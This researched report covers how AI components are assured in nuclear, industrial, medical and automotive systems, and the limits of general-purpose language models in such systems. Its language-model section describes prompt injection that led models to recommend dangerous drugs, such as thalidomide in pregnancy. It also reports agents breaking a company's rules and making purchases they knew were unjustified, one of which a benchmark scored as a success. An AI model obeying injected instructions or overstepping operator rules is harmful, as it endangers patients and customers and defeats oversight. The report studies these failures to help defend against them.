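In the first project, one network examines X-ray images of welds and clears those without defects, and another decides which defects matter. A radiographer reviews every image with a serious defect but only a sample of those the AI has cleared. The system has the industry's existing target of detecting 90 per cent of serious defects, shown with 95 per cent confidence. A test on 29 independent defects would be enough to show this if the system found them all.

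Real defects are scarce because the welding is good, so developers may have to use artificial ones and justify them. The sampling also offers little protection against missed defects. If the radiographer rechecks one cleared image in twenty, a person will never see about 95 per cent of the defects the system misses. The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the tests cannot show how many sound welds the system would reject.

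In the waste project, a camera system picks out particular items and a conventional gamma detector then measures their radioactivity. The current manual process, which also uses gamma checks, has put no waste in the wrong category, while the AI finds only about 80 per cent of the items. The gamma detector is a good safeguard because it measures the dangerous property directly, whereas no instrument can directly measure whether something is a pedestrian. As described, however, the detector checks only the items the AI has identified, so the operator needs another way to find the rest. The potential savings from sorting mixed waste across the UK's old nuclear sites are more than £400 million.

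ONR found no fundamental conflict between these designs and existing British rules, which set goals and leave operators to show how they meet them. It did not approve either design. Research that ONR commissioned found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, though ONR sees signs that suitable design of the surrounding system could make some uses acceptable. One of the research reports, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), excludes components that keep learning in service, because showing that every possible change is safe would probably be infeasible.

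An international exercise reached similar conclusions about a system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says that the participants, who included seven regulators and technical bodies, thought explanations of the AI's output were not enough where safety depends on that output, and still wanted several independent layers of protection.

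Learned components have so far been used mostly in regions 1 and 3. According to *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* in Communications of the ACM, American plants have used AI to predict maintenance and plan fuel reloads, and Diablo Canyon in California announced a tool for searching millions of pages of documents. The NRC told the magazine that it had received no requests to use AI in the activities it regulates. In Britain, ONR reported in April 2024 that no civil nuclear site used AI to perform a critical safety or security function, and two years later it still knew of only limited operational use.

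The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and judged them generally sufficient for AI. (Its web pages have been replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026.) The gaps often concern plant staff. For example, some guides describe how to keep a control room habitable for staff during an accident, and these would need a different purpose if a plant ran without staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

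### General industry

Factories, chemical plants and railways mostly follow IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 at most one in 100 million.

The 2010 edition lists AI in a table of software techniques, with no recommendation for or against it at level 1 and "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. The entry concerns the use of AI to correct faults while a system is running, and a developer may use a technique that is not recommended after giving a detailed reason. It is therefore not a ban, although engineers often cite it as one. The table does not specify what evidence a neural network needs.

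ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, begins to fill the gap by asking two questions. The first is how well existing methods can deal with the technology:

- **Class I:** engineers can apply existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** nobody knows of sufficient methods.

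The second question is what the AI does. It may make automatic decisions inside a safety function, help engineers develop such a function, affect safety only indirectly, or be separated by design so that it cannot affect safety at all. A small network that replaces a known formula might be in class I, and the pedestrian detector could be in class II at best. The detector would need much less evidence if it only counted passers-by for a shop.

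A technical report can only inform and advise. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements that an assessor can check, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. Deciding whether the extra methods for a class II component are good enough will still be difficult, and there is no agreed list of methods for perception yet.

### European products

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and pressure equipment. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The AI in such a component counts as high-risk when the product's own law requires an outside body to assess the product.

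A neural network that uses a camera to keep lift doors from closing on someone is high-risk, because it performs a safety function and European law requires an outside body to assess lifts. A network that predicts which floor the empty lift should wait at is not high-risk, as long as a bad prediction only makes people wait. This condition is needed because the definition also covers components that have no safety purpose but could hurt someone if they failed.

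A separate list in the Act covers safety components used to manage road traffic and supply water, gas, heating and electricity. Medical devices also fall under the product rules, and their regulators have done the most to address updates.

The manufacturer of a high-risk component must manage risks throughout the component's life, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give users clear instructions. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. People must be able to oversee the component and know about automation bias. The manufacturer must state how accurate the component is and show that it is robust and secure.

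The Act sets no minimum accuracy or failure rate, so compliance depends on what an assessor accepts as "sufficient" or "appropriate". European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to comply. The standards were late, which was the main reason for postponing the obligations. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates as follows.

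| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cars and aircraft are exceptions. The Act does not impose these duties on them directly, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. The maker of the pedestrian detector therefore answers to vehicle regulators, while the maker of the lift's very similar network must comply with the AI Act.

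### Why the answers differ

| Sector | Who decides, and when | Main evidence | Where learned components are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Regulator, before use | Learning assurance and agreed methods for each project | Advice to pilots |
| Cars under the UN rules | Approval authority, before sale | Safety case, audits and several kinds of test | Whole driving task, once the rules are in force |
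| Cars in the United States | Manufacturer, with recalls afterwards | Self-certification and crash reports | Whole driving task in some cities |
| Nuclear plants | Operator and regulator, before use | Safety case that relies on other layers | Maintenance, planning and document search |
| EU products under the AI Act | Manufacturer and outside assessor, before sale | Documented risk management, data quality and accuracy | Varies by product |

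Some of these differences follow from how much experience each sector can collect. A few thousand driverless taxis drive hundreds of millions of miles, and human drivers crash often enough to allow a comparison. The world's roughly 440 power reactors run for fewer than four million hours a year in total, and their protection systems rarely have to act. A learned protection system could run for decades without producing enough evidence to judge it.

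How much a guard can contribute also depends on the fallback. A reactor can shut down and a lift can keep its doors open, so their safety arguments can rely mostly on a conventional guard. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. Few guards in an aircraft can bring it to a safe state by themselves, which may partly explain why aviation regulators give guards so little credit and nuclear regulators give them so much.

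People who live near a reactor gain little from an AI system that saves its operator money, but a mistake could cause an accident that affects them for decades. Pedestrians also bear a risk from driverless taxis, which they never agreed to share the road with. But human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so delaying a safer car also leads to deaths, and these matter as much as deaths from a premature approval. A nuclear regulator who waits for better evidence about a waste-sorting camera seldom has to weigh such harms from delay, because the existing process already works.

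## What keeps a component acceptable after it or its surroundings change?

Regulators in all these sectors accept one version of a component for one operating domain. The evidence comes from testing particular weights on particular data, so it may no longer hold once developers retrain the component. The evidence can also go out of date when the component hasn't changed. For example, if rental scooters appear in a city a year after a pedestrian detector enters service, the test images no longer match the streets.

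Medical regulators have done the most work on both problems, because makers want to update their software often and hospitals differ from one another.

### An update that is better on average

Suppose software flags brain scans that show bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them first. The maker retrains the software on more data and tests both versions on the same 10,000 patients with a bleed.

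| Patients with a bleed | Number | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier brain surgery | 9,500 | 8,930 (94%) | 9,215 (97%) |
| Earlier brain surgery | 500 | 450 (90%) | 400 (80%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,380 (93.8%) | 9,615 (96.2%) |

The new version finds 235 more bleeds overall, but it misses bleeds in 100 surgical patients instead of 50. A maker who looked only at the totals in the bottom row would not see this decline and would release the new version.

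Conventional programs can also get worse after a change, but their developers can usually trace the functions it affects and retest them. Retraining can alter every weight, so any earlier test result may no longer hold. Even the group that improved may contain new failures. Its net gain of 285 could consist of 385 bleeds that only the new version finds and 100 that only the old one found. Radiologists who had learned what the old version tends to miss would not expect the new one to miss those 100.

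A subgroup comparison needs enough patients. With only 20 surgical patients in the test, the old version would find about 18 bleeds and the new one about 16, and chance could easily produce that difference.

### When only the surroundings change

A hospital may buy a scanner that produces images with a different contrast, or doctors may adopt a new definition of a disease that changes the right answer for the same patient. Engineers call such changes drift. A change in the proportion of sick patients alone changes how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if the component is as accurate as before on both sick and healthy patients.

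Suppose a component detects 90 per cent of sick patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If only 20 are sick, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from half to less than one in six, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

### The Epic sepsis model

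Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic patient records. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

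Epic had reported that its model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases there (67 per cent) and raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

That test does not show that the model had got worse, since it may never have worked as well at Michigan as in the hospitals that supplied Epic's data. A clearer case of drift came in spring 2020, when covid patients filled the wards and the Michigan hospital switched the alerts off because so many were spurious. In a related study of 24 hospitals, alerts rose by 43 per cent while patient numbers fell by 35 per cent, so the rate per patient more than doubled. Severe covid can cause sepsis, so some of the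 extra alerts were probably justified.

Epic objected to the Michigan test, saying that hospitals are supposed to adjust the alert setting to their own patients. In 2022 it revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Local training treats each hospital as a separate operating domain, but it also gives each hospital a different version of the model that someone has to test.

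The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed Epic's model. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI-enabled devices are in the middle-risk class and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and tested performance. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, while devices in the highest-risk class generally need clinical evidence and full approval.

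The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of AI-based devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported that 96 per cent of the devices had come through the 510(k) pathway when the list had 1,247 entries.

A device can be cleared as equivalent to an older one that was itself cleared the same way. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 analysis, warns that gaps in the evidence can spread along such a chain. The procedure also assesses a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. A maker who wants to change it significantly normally has to apply again.

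### Changes agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes before the maker has made them. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022. The agency finalised its advice on AI in December 2024 and reissued it the following August as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change, such as retraining on new data, accepting pictures from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients.
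- **The modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what result counts as a pass.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a change plan with a hypothetical intensive-care alarm. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects unstable patients almost as often as the original did. If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it and update the labelling without a new application. But if the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new review before advertising this, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

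A change that fails its tests stays out of the product unless the maker can show that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review too. The agency will consider updates that software makes automatically but wants makers to set boundaries on them.

Makers must compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, if each update were allowed to be 3 percentage points worse than the last, four updates could each pass and still leave the device 12 points worse than the original.

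*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version when this information is missing. The researchers, who include staff of the company that makes Fibresolve, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

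| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed on about ten patients. Since the second was right six more times than the first, it must have corrected about eight diagnoses and introduced about two errors. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, in whom IPF is hardest to see, both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases.

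The plan required the results to rule out a fall in sensitivity of more than 10 percentage points. The second version passed easily, since the plausible range for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. But the limit is generous, because a fall of 10 points would mean finding 31 per cent of patients instead of 41, about a quarter fewer. Data from the same 300 patients had also supported the original authorisation, and in its guidance the FDA asks makers how they will keep a reused test set independent.

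Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Only 72 per cent of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent.

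The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the maker defined the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A maker might therefore write "retraining to improve performance", which would cover the brain-scan update that failed for surgical patients.

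### How good was the evidence to begin with?

Comparing a new version with the original is reassuring only if the original was good. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 study of 903 devices, found that about half had a reported clinical performance study when they were authorised, and a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Only 2 per cent of the studies were randomised trials. Less than a third gave separate results for men and women, and only a quarter dealt with age groups. Where a device has no published results for a group, nobody outside the company can check whether an update has harmed that group.

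The analysis of 1,357 devices found only three that anyone had tested for their effect on patients' health. A test on stored scans can be good evidence that software finds bleeds, but it cannot show that patients do better, since that depends on whether doctors act on the alerts in time.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. A 2026 study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall, and that few devices had been formally withdrawn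 from the market.

Recalls are a rough measure of safety. Many software recalls end with a correction, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. A device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may be checking it. The association between recalls and missing studies is a reason to ask for studies, but it does not prove that a study would have prevented any particular recall.

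### Monitoring without the right answers

A component can get worse without crashing or reporting an error. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that processor and memory use can look normal while a model's performance declines. Injury reports may also miss the decline. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, explains that gradual deterioration is not a reportable event for the FDA's adverse event database.

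Hospitals and makers therefore need a log. For each brain scan, it could record the software version, the scanner model, the patient's age group, the score, whether the software raised an alert, the radiologist's conclusion and any later diagnosis. Nirujan and colleagues add the origin of the training data, the training settings and the test results of each version. With these records, an investigator can tell whether a problem began with an update or a new scanner.

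The right answer often arrives weeks later or never, so engineers first look for changes in the inputs and outputs. Suppose the software normally flags 5 per cent of scans. Out of 1,000 scans a week, it should flag about 50, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

A common rule is to investigate when a count is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means below 29 or above 71 alerts a week. A week with 25 alerts would trigger an investigation. However, if the software began to miss ten bleeds a week and raise ten extra false alarms, the total would still be 50 and the rule would not detect the problem. The count can also change for a harmless reason, for instance if a nearby hospital closes and its patients come to this one.

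Hospitals can tell whether accuracy has fallen only by checking the software's results against correct answers. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the report provides an answer within hours, though automation bias may affect it. Otherwise, clinicians can re-read a random sample. The sample must include scans the software did not flag, because those contain any bleeds it missed.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, summarises, recommends that makers have a plan for detecting and responding to changes in performance. Its guidance on change control asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. Going back helps if an update caused the problem. If the hospital's new scanner caused it, the earlier version may fail as well, and the hospital has to exclude that scanner or switch the software off. (Monitors that act within seconds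 deal with single dangerous outputs, not with a slow decline.)

### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case written before release describes the component and its surroundings at that time. Several recent proposals would link the case to measurements taken during use, so that a bad result casts doubt on a particular one of its claims. UL 4600 already requires such measurements for self-driving vehicles and calls them safety performance indicators. For the brain-scan software, these indicators might look like this.

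| Claim in the case | Measurement in use | Response if it crosses its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scans resemble those in the tests | Share from scanner models that nobody tested | Exclude those scanners until someone has |
| The software finds at least 93% of bleeds | Comparison with radiologists' reports | Switch off and investigate |
| Staff act on alerts within ten minutes | Time from alert to reading | Check whether false alarms have increased |

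*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to aviation's existing certification process. The proposal is a conceptual framework based on published work and expert interviews. Some of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed turn requirements into rules that a computer can check, and automatically block an update if its test results are too low or nobody can verify where its data came from. Their review found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic use. An automatic check also applies only the limits that someone wrote down, so it would have passed the brain-scan update if the only limit had been on the overall detection rate.

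The main objection is that continuous assurance could shift risk from approval to use. The FDA raised this possibility in August 2026, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper is not guidance, and comments closed on 19 October. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that older FDA guidance already allowed this in some cases, but that the agency has been reluctant to do it.

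There is a good argument for the trade. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports the FDA's view that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Some failures will appear only in use, however long the regulator waits, and patients who could have benefited from the device go without it in the meantime.

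But monitoring finds failures only after they have happened to patients. Suppose the software begins to miss ten bleeds a week, and nobody routinely reads the scans it clears. If clinicians re-read a random 5 per cent of the cleared scans, they will find one missed bleed every two weeks on average. A rule to withdraw the software after three such finds would take about six weeks to trigger, and by then the software would have missed about 60 bleeds. Re-reading a fifth of the cleared scans would cut this to about 15, but clinicians would have to re-read four times as many scans.

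The trade is easier to defend where mistakes are found quickly and doctors can still correct them. It also requires someone with the power to stop a product that is already earning money. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release.

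## Can a general-purpose language model be a component of a critical system?

Change control plans are written for companies that train the models in their own devices. Many companies now want to build in a general-purpose model that another company trained. A large language model is a neural network that receives text, called a prompt, and produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time. Vision-language models also accept pictures, and vision-language-action models turn pictures and instructions into movements such as steering and braking.

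The evidence needed for a general-purpose language model differs greatly depending on whether it gives advice, acts directly or helps with engineering. A hospital could use one to tell patients whether they need to see a doctor. A carmaker could let passengers say "stop here" and have the model operate the controls. An engineering firm could have a model write the code for a brake controller, in which case the model itself would not run in the car.

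### What the buyer cannot know

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, distinguishes upstream assurance, which concerns the model as its supplier built it, from downstream assurance, which concerns its use in a particular car. A carmaker can do both for a pedestrian detector it trains itself, but if it buys a language model, it has no control over the training data or the training, and usually little access to technical details.

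The operating domain is also hard to state. "Dry city streets in daylight" still describes where the car may drive, but the model's input now includes anything a passenger might say. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the rest and check that the tests cover them.

The supplier may replace the model at any time. A buyer can prevent this by contract, or by running a model with published weights on its own computers. Either keeps the version the same, but the training data usually remain unknown. Adapting the model with extra training also carries a risk. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour.

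Buyers often control a model by adding written instructions to its prompt, such as "refuse dangerous requests". Bloomfield and Rushby have compared this to a fox guarding the henhouse, because the model is being relied on to restrain itself.

EASA suggests that regulators ask what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and what they can review directly. If the model is bought from a supplier, what they can review may depend on what the supplier is willing to show.

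### Which evidence survives

| Evidence | What the buyer can still do | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect separate test cases | Any check on the training data |
| Measurement | Measure the error rate of one version | Confidence that the rate holds for other wordings |
| Proof | Prove properties of a program that checks the output | Useful proofs about the model itself |
| Failure-free testing | Apply the 3/*p* rule to one version | The result, whenever the supplier changes the model |
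| Guards | Block actions that break a precise rule | A simple check on free text |

A hospital can write its own test cases and keep them secret from its developers. But if it takes the cases from published sources, it can't show that the model didn't see them in training.

Formal verifiers have handled some problems on an image network with 138 million weights. Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, has 70 billion weights, about 500 times as many. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise property to prove, and nobody can precisely define good medical advice, or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

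Testing still works, but it takes time. To rule out a rate of dangerous answers above one in 10,000 requests, testers need about 30,000 requests without a dangerous answer. If the supplier then replaces the model, the testers need another 30,000.

### Same question, different answer

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, whereas a conventional detector normally gives the same output for the same picture. The variation arises partly because suppliers usually build in some randomness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned the randomness off where the supplier allowed it, and results still varied between runs. One possible cause is rounding, which can change with the load on the supplier's computers.

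They tested 15 models as agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It is also 1 for five failures, so it measures how repeatable the result is, not how good. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

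Over about two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, although newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate better and they broke the rules of a simulated customer-service job less often. None of the tasks was safety-critical, and the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been superseded.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 older models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but for some models, more than a fifth of the answers to the original questions received a different grade from most of the answers to the rewordings. With GPT-3.5 on one set of questions, accuracy went from 52.3 to 52.7 per cent while the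 grade changed on 16.5 per cent of questions. A developer who compared only average accuracy would miss these changes.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in medical advice. Doctors and five language models read descriptions of patients and decided whether they could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers counted the majority verdict of three doctors on the original description as the right answer. GPT-4o agreed with it 91.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors (90.5 per cent). When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a more emotional or colloquial tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

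A change of tone might make a case sound more urgent, so the researchers also did a separate analysis of only the cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same after rewriting. The figures are averages over changes to the tone and to the patient's stated gender.

| | Change in accuracy after rewriting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
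| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The doctors' result is stable partly because of how the researchers selected the cases, but the selection does not explain why two of the models did so much worse. MedGemma was the most stable model and also the least accurate on the original descriptions, so a hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on tidy test cases might choose badly. All five models are old, and a hospital would have to repeat the test on the model it planned to use.

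Real patients also reveal their symptoms gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that six models, given a case step by step, relied heavily on the first complaint and made little use of later evidence. Different prompting methods did not solve the problem.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. Anyone who can add text to its input can therefore try to give it instructions, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone might add a sentence to a web page or a patient's letter telling the model to recommend a particular drug.

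*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of the conversations, a program secretly added instructions to the patient's message, sometimes with invented research to support a dangerous drug. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an attack, compared with 4 of 108 without one.

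The researchers then tried to make three leading models of 2025 recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None did so without the attack. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they do show that the weakness exists. The researchers assumed there was malicious software in the patient's browser, which could perhaps have altered the displayed answer anyway. Hidden text in a document that the model has to read would be more worrying, because the attacker would not need access to the patient's computer.

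Prompt injection undermines statistical testing, which relies on test inputs resembling those in service. An attacker chooses inputs to cause failures and can repeat any that work many times. Even 30,000 ordinary conversations without a dangerous answer would provide almost no evidence about the failure rate under attack.

### Advice to a person

As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The assistant's usefulness depends on its user catching the other 10 per cent. A nurse who has examined the patient has some basis for rejecting bad advice, although automation bias makes the nurse less likely to reject it. A patient at home who asks because they don't know the answer has much less basis for rejecting it.

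In 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the American CISA and Australia's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for power stations, water works and similar plants. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It says smaller predictive models can be used close to the machinery, for instance to spot a failing pump. Language models typically belong on the business network, where they might analyse data exported from the plant. This arrangement keeps a bad answer or an injected instruction from reaching the plant's controls, as long as staff don't act on it without checking.

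### Direct action

Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. It transcribes what the driver says and passes the text to a language model, which selects a short program for the car to run. The researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models and did not drive a real car.

| Model | Slowest response | Distance covered meanwhile at 60 km/h | Agreement with a keyword rule |
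|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.6 s | 77 m | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.5 s | 76 m | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.2 s | 87 m | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 105 s | 1.75 km | 63% |

The keyword rule is too crude for the last column to measure accuracy. For example, the rule responds to "please speed up" by changing to the left lane. Individual failures are more informative. GPT-3.5 responded to "Stop here please" by apologizing that it could not help. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the transcriber missed all of "Slow down and move to the right lane", so the model received an empty message and chose the left lane.

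A newer model might respond correctly to 30 stop commands out of 30, but that would rule out only a failure rate above about 10 per cent. A designer could use a conventional program to detect the word "stop", so that this command did not depend on the model. Feakins and colleagues also drafted a safety argument for the hazard of delayed steering but had to leave parts of it incomplete. They could not show, for instance, how a monitor would detect that the model had misinterpreted the driver.

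Waymo gives a language-based model a narrower job. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini and adapted with Waymo's driving data, that helps interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, the model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo trains smaller models to imitate the large one so that they can run quickly in the car. Waymo and Google have the same parent company, so Waymo probably knows far more about its model than an ordinary buyer would.

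In Waymo's vehicles, a separate onboard layer checks each path that the driving model proposes. Waymo (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable, and its vice president of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, producing convincing but false output. But the checking layer is also based on AI, so assessors cannot have the same confidence in it as in a checker so simple that it may have no faults. They therefore have to measure its value.

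### A safety case for spoken instructions

In a car that obeys spoken instructions, a passenger can create a hazard by asking for something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends the usual automotive hazard analysis, which covers what happens when a function fails, to include such requests. It also lists "safe events", in which the car should do what it is told.

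The result is two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern splits its claim by situation, such as crossing a junction, overtaking or reversing. The researchers applied both patterns to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator.

A safety case needs both claims, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless or even dangerous. GPT-3.5's refusal to stop is a failure of the second. The two kinds of failure also trade off against each other, like a pedestrian detector's misses and false alarms.

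The weak point is the split into nine situations, which doesn't cover the range of language passengers can use. "Turn left" may be safe at one junction and fatal at the next, and a passenger can phrase the request in countless ways. The researchers leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work, so their patterns do not yet deal with prompt injection.

### What a record of actions can establish

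An agent's log of its actions gives assessors more to examine than a final answer alone. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled simulated customers of a telephone company. Under the benchmark's own scoring, which is based mainly on the outcome, 231 runs failed. Huang then added other checks one at a time.

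| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Wrong outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Actions that break the company's written rules | 391 |
| Support checker | Actions whose reasons the agent had already found to be false | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns that tend to come before a failure | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway, against the rules. The benchmark counted this as a success. In another run, the agent twice confirmed that a customer had plenty of data left, then charged them for more. The purchase broke no written rule, but the only possible reason for it, that the customer needed more data, was false.

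No check flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang warns that this is not evidence that they were acceptable, since each check detects only the kind of failure it was designed for. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message, but even this perfect record rules out only a violation rate above 2.6 per cent. The 456 runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so Huang counts them as 114 independent cases.

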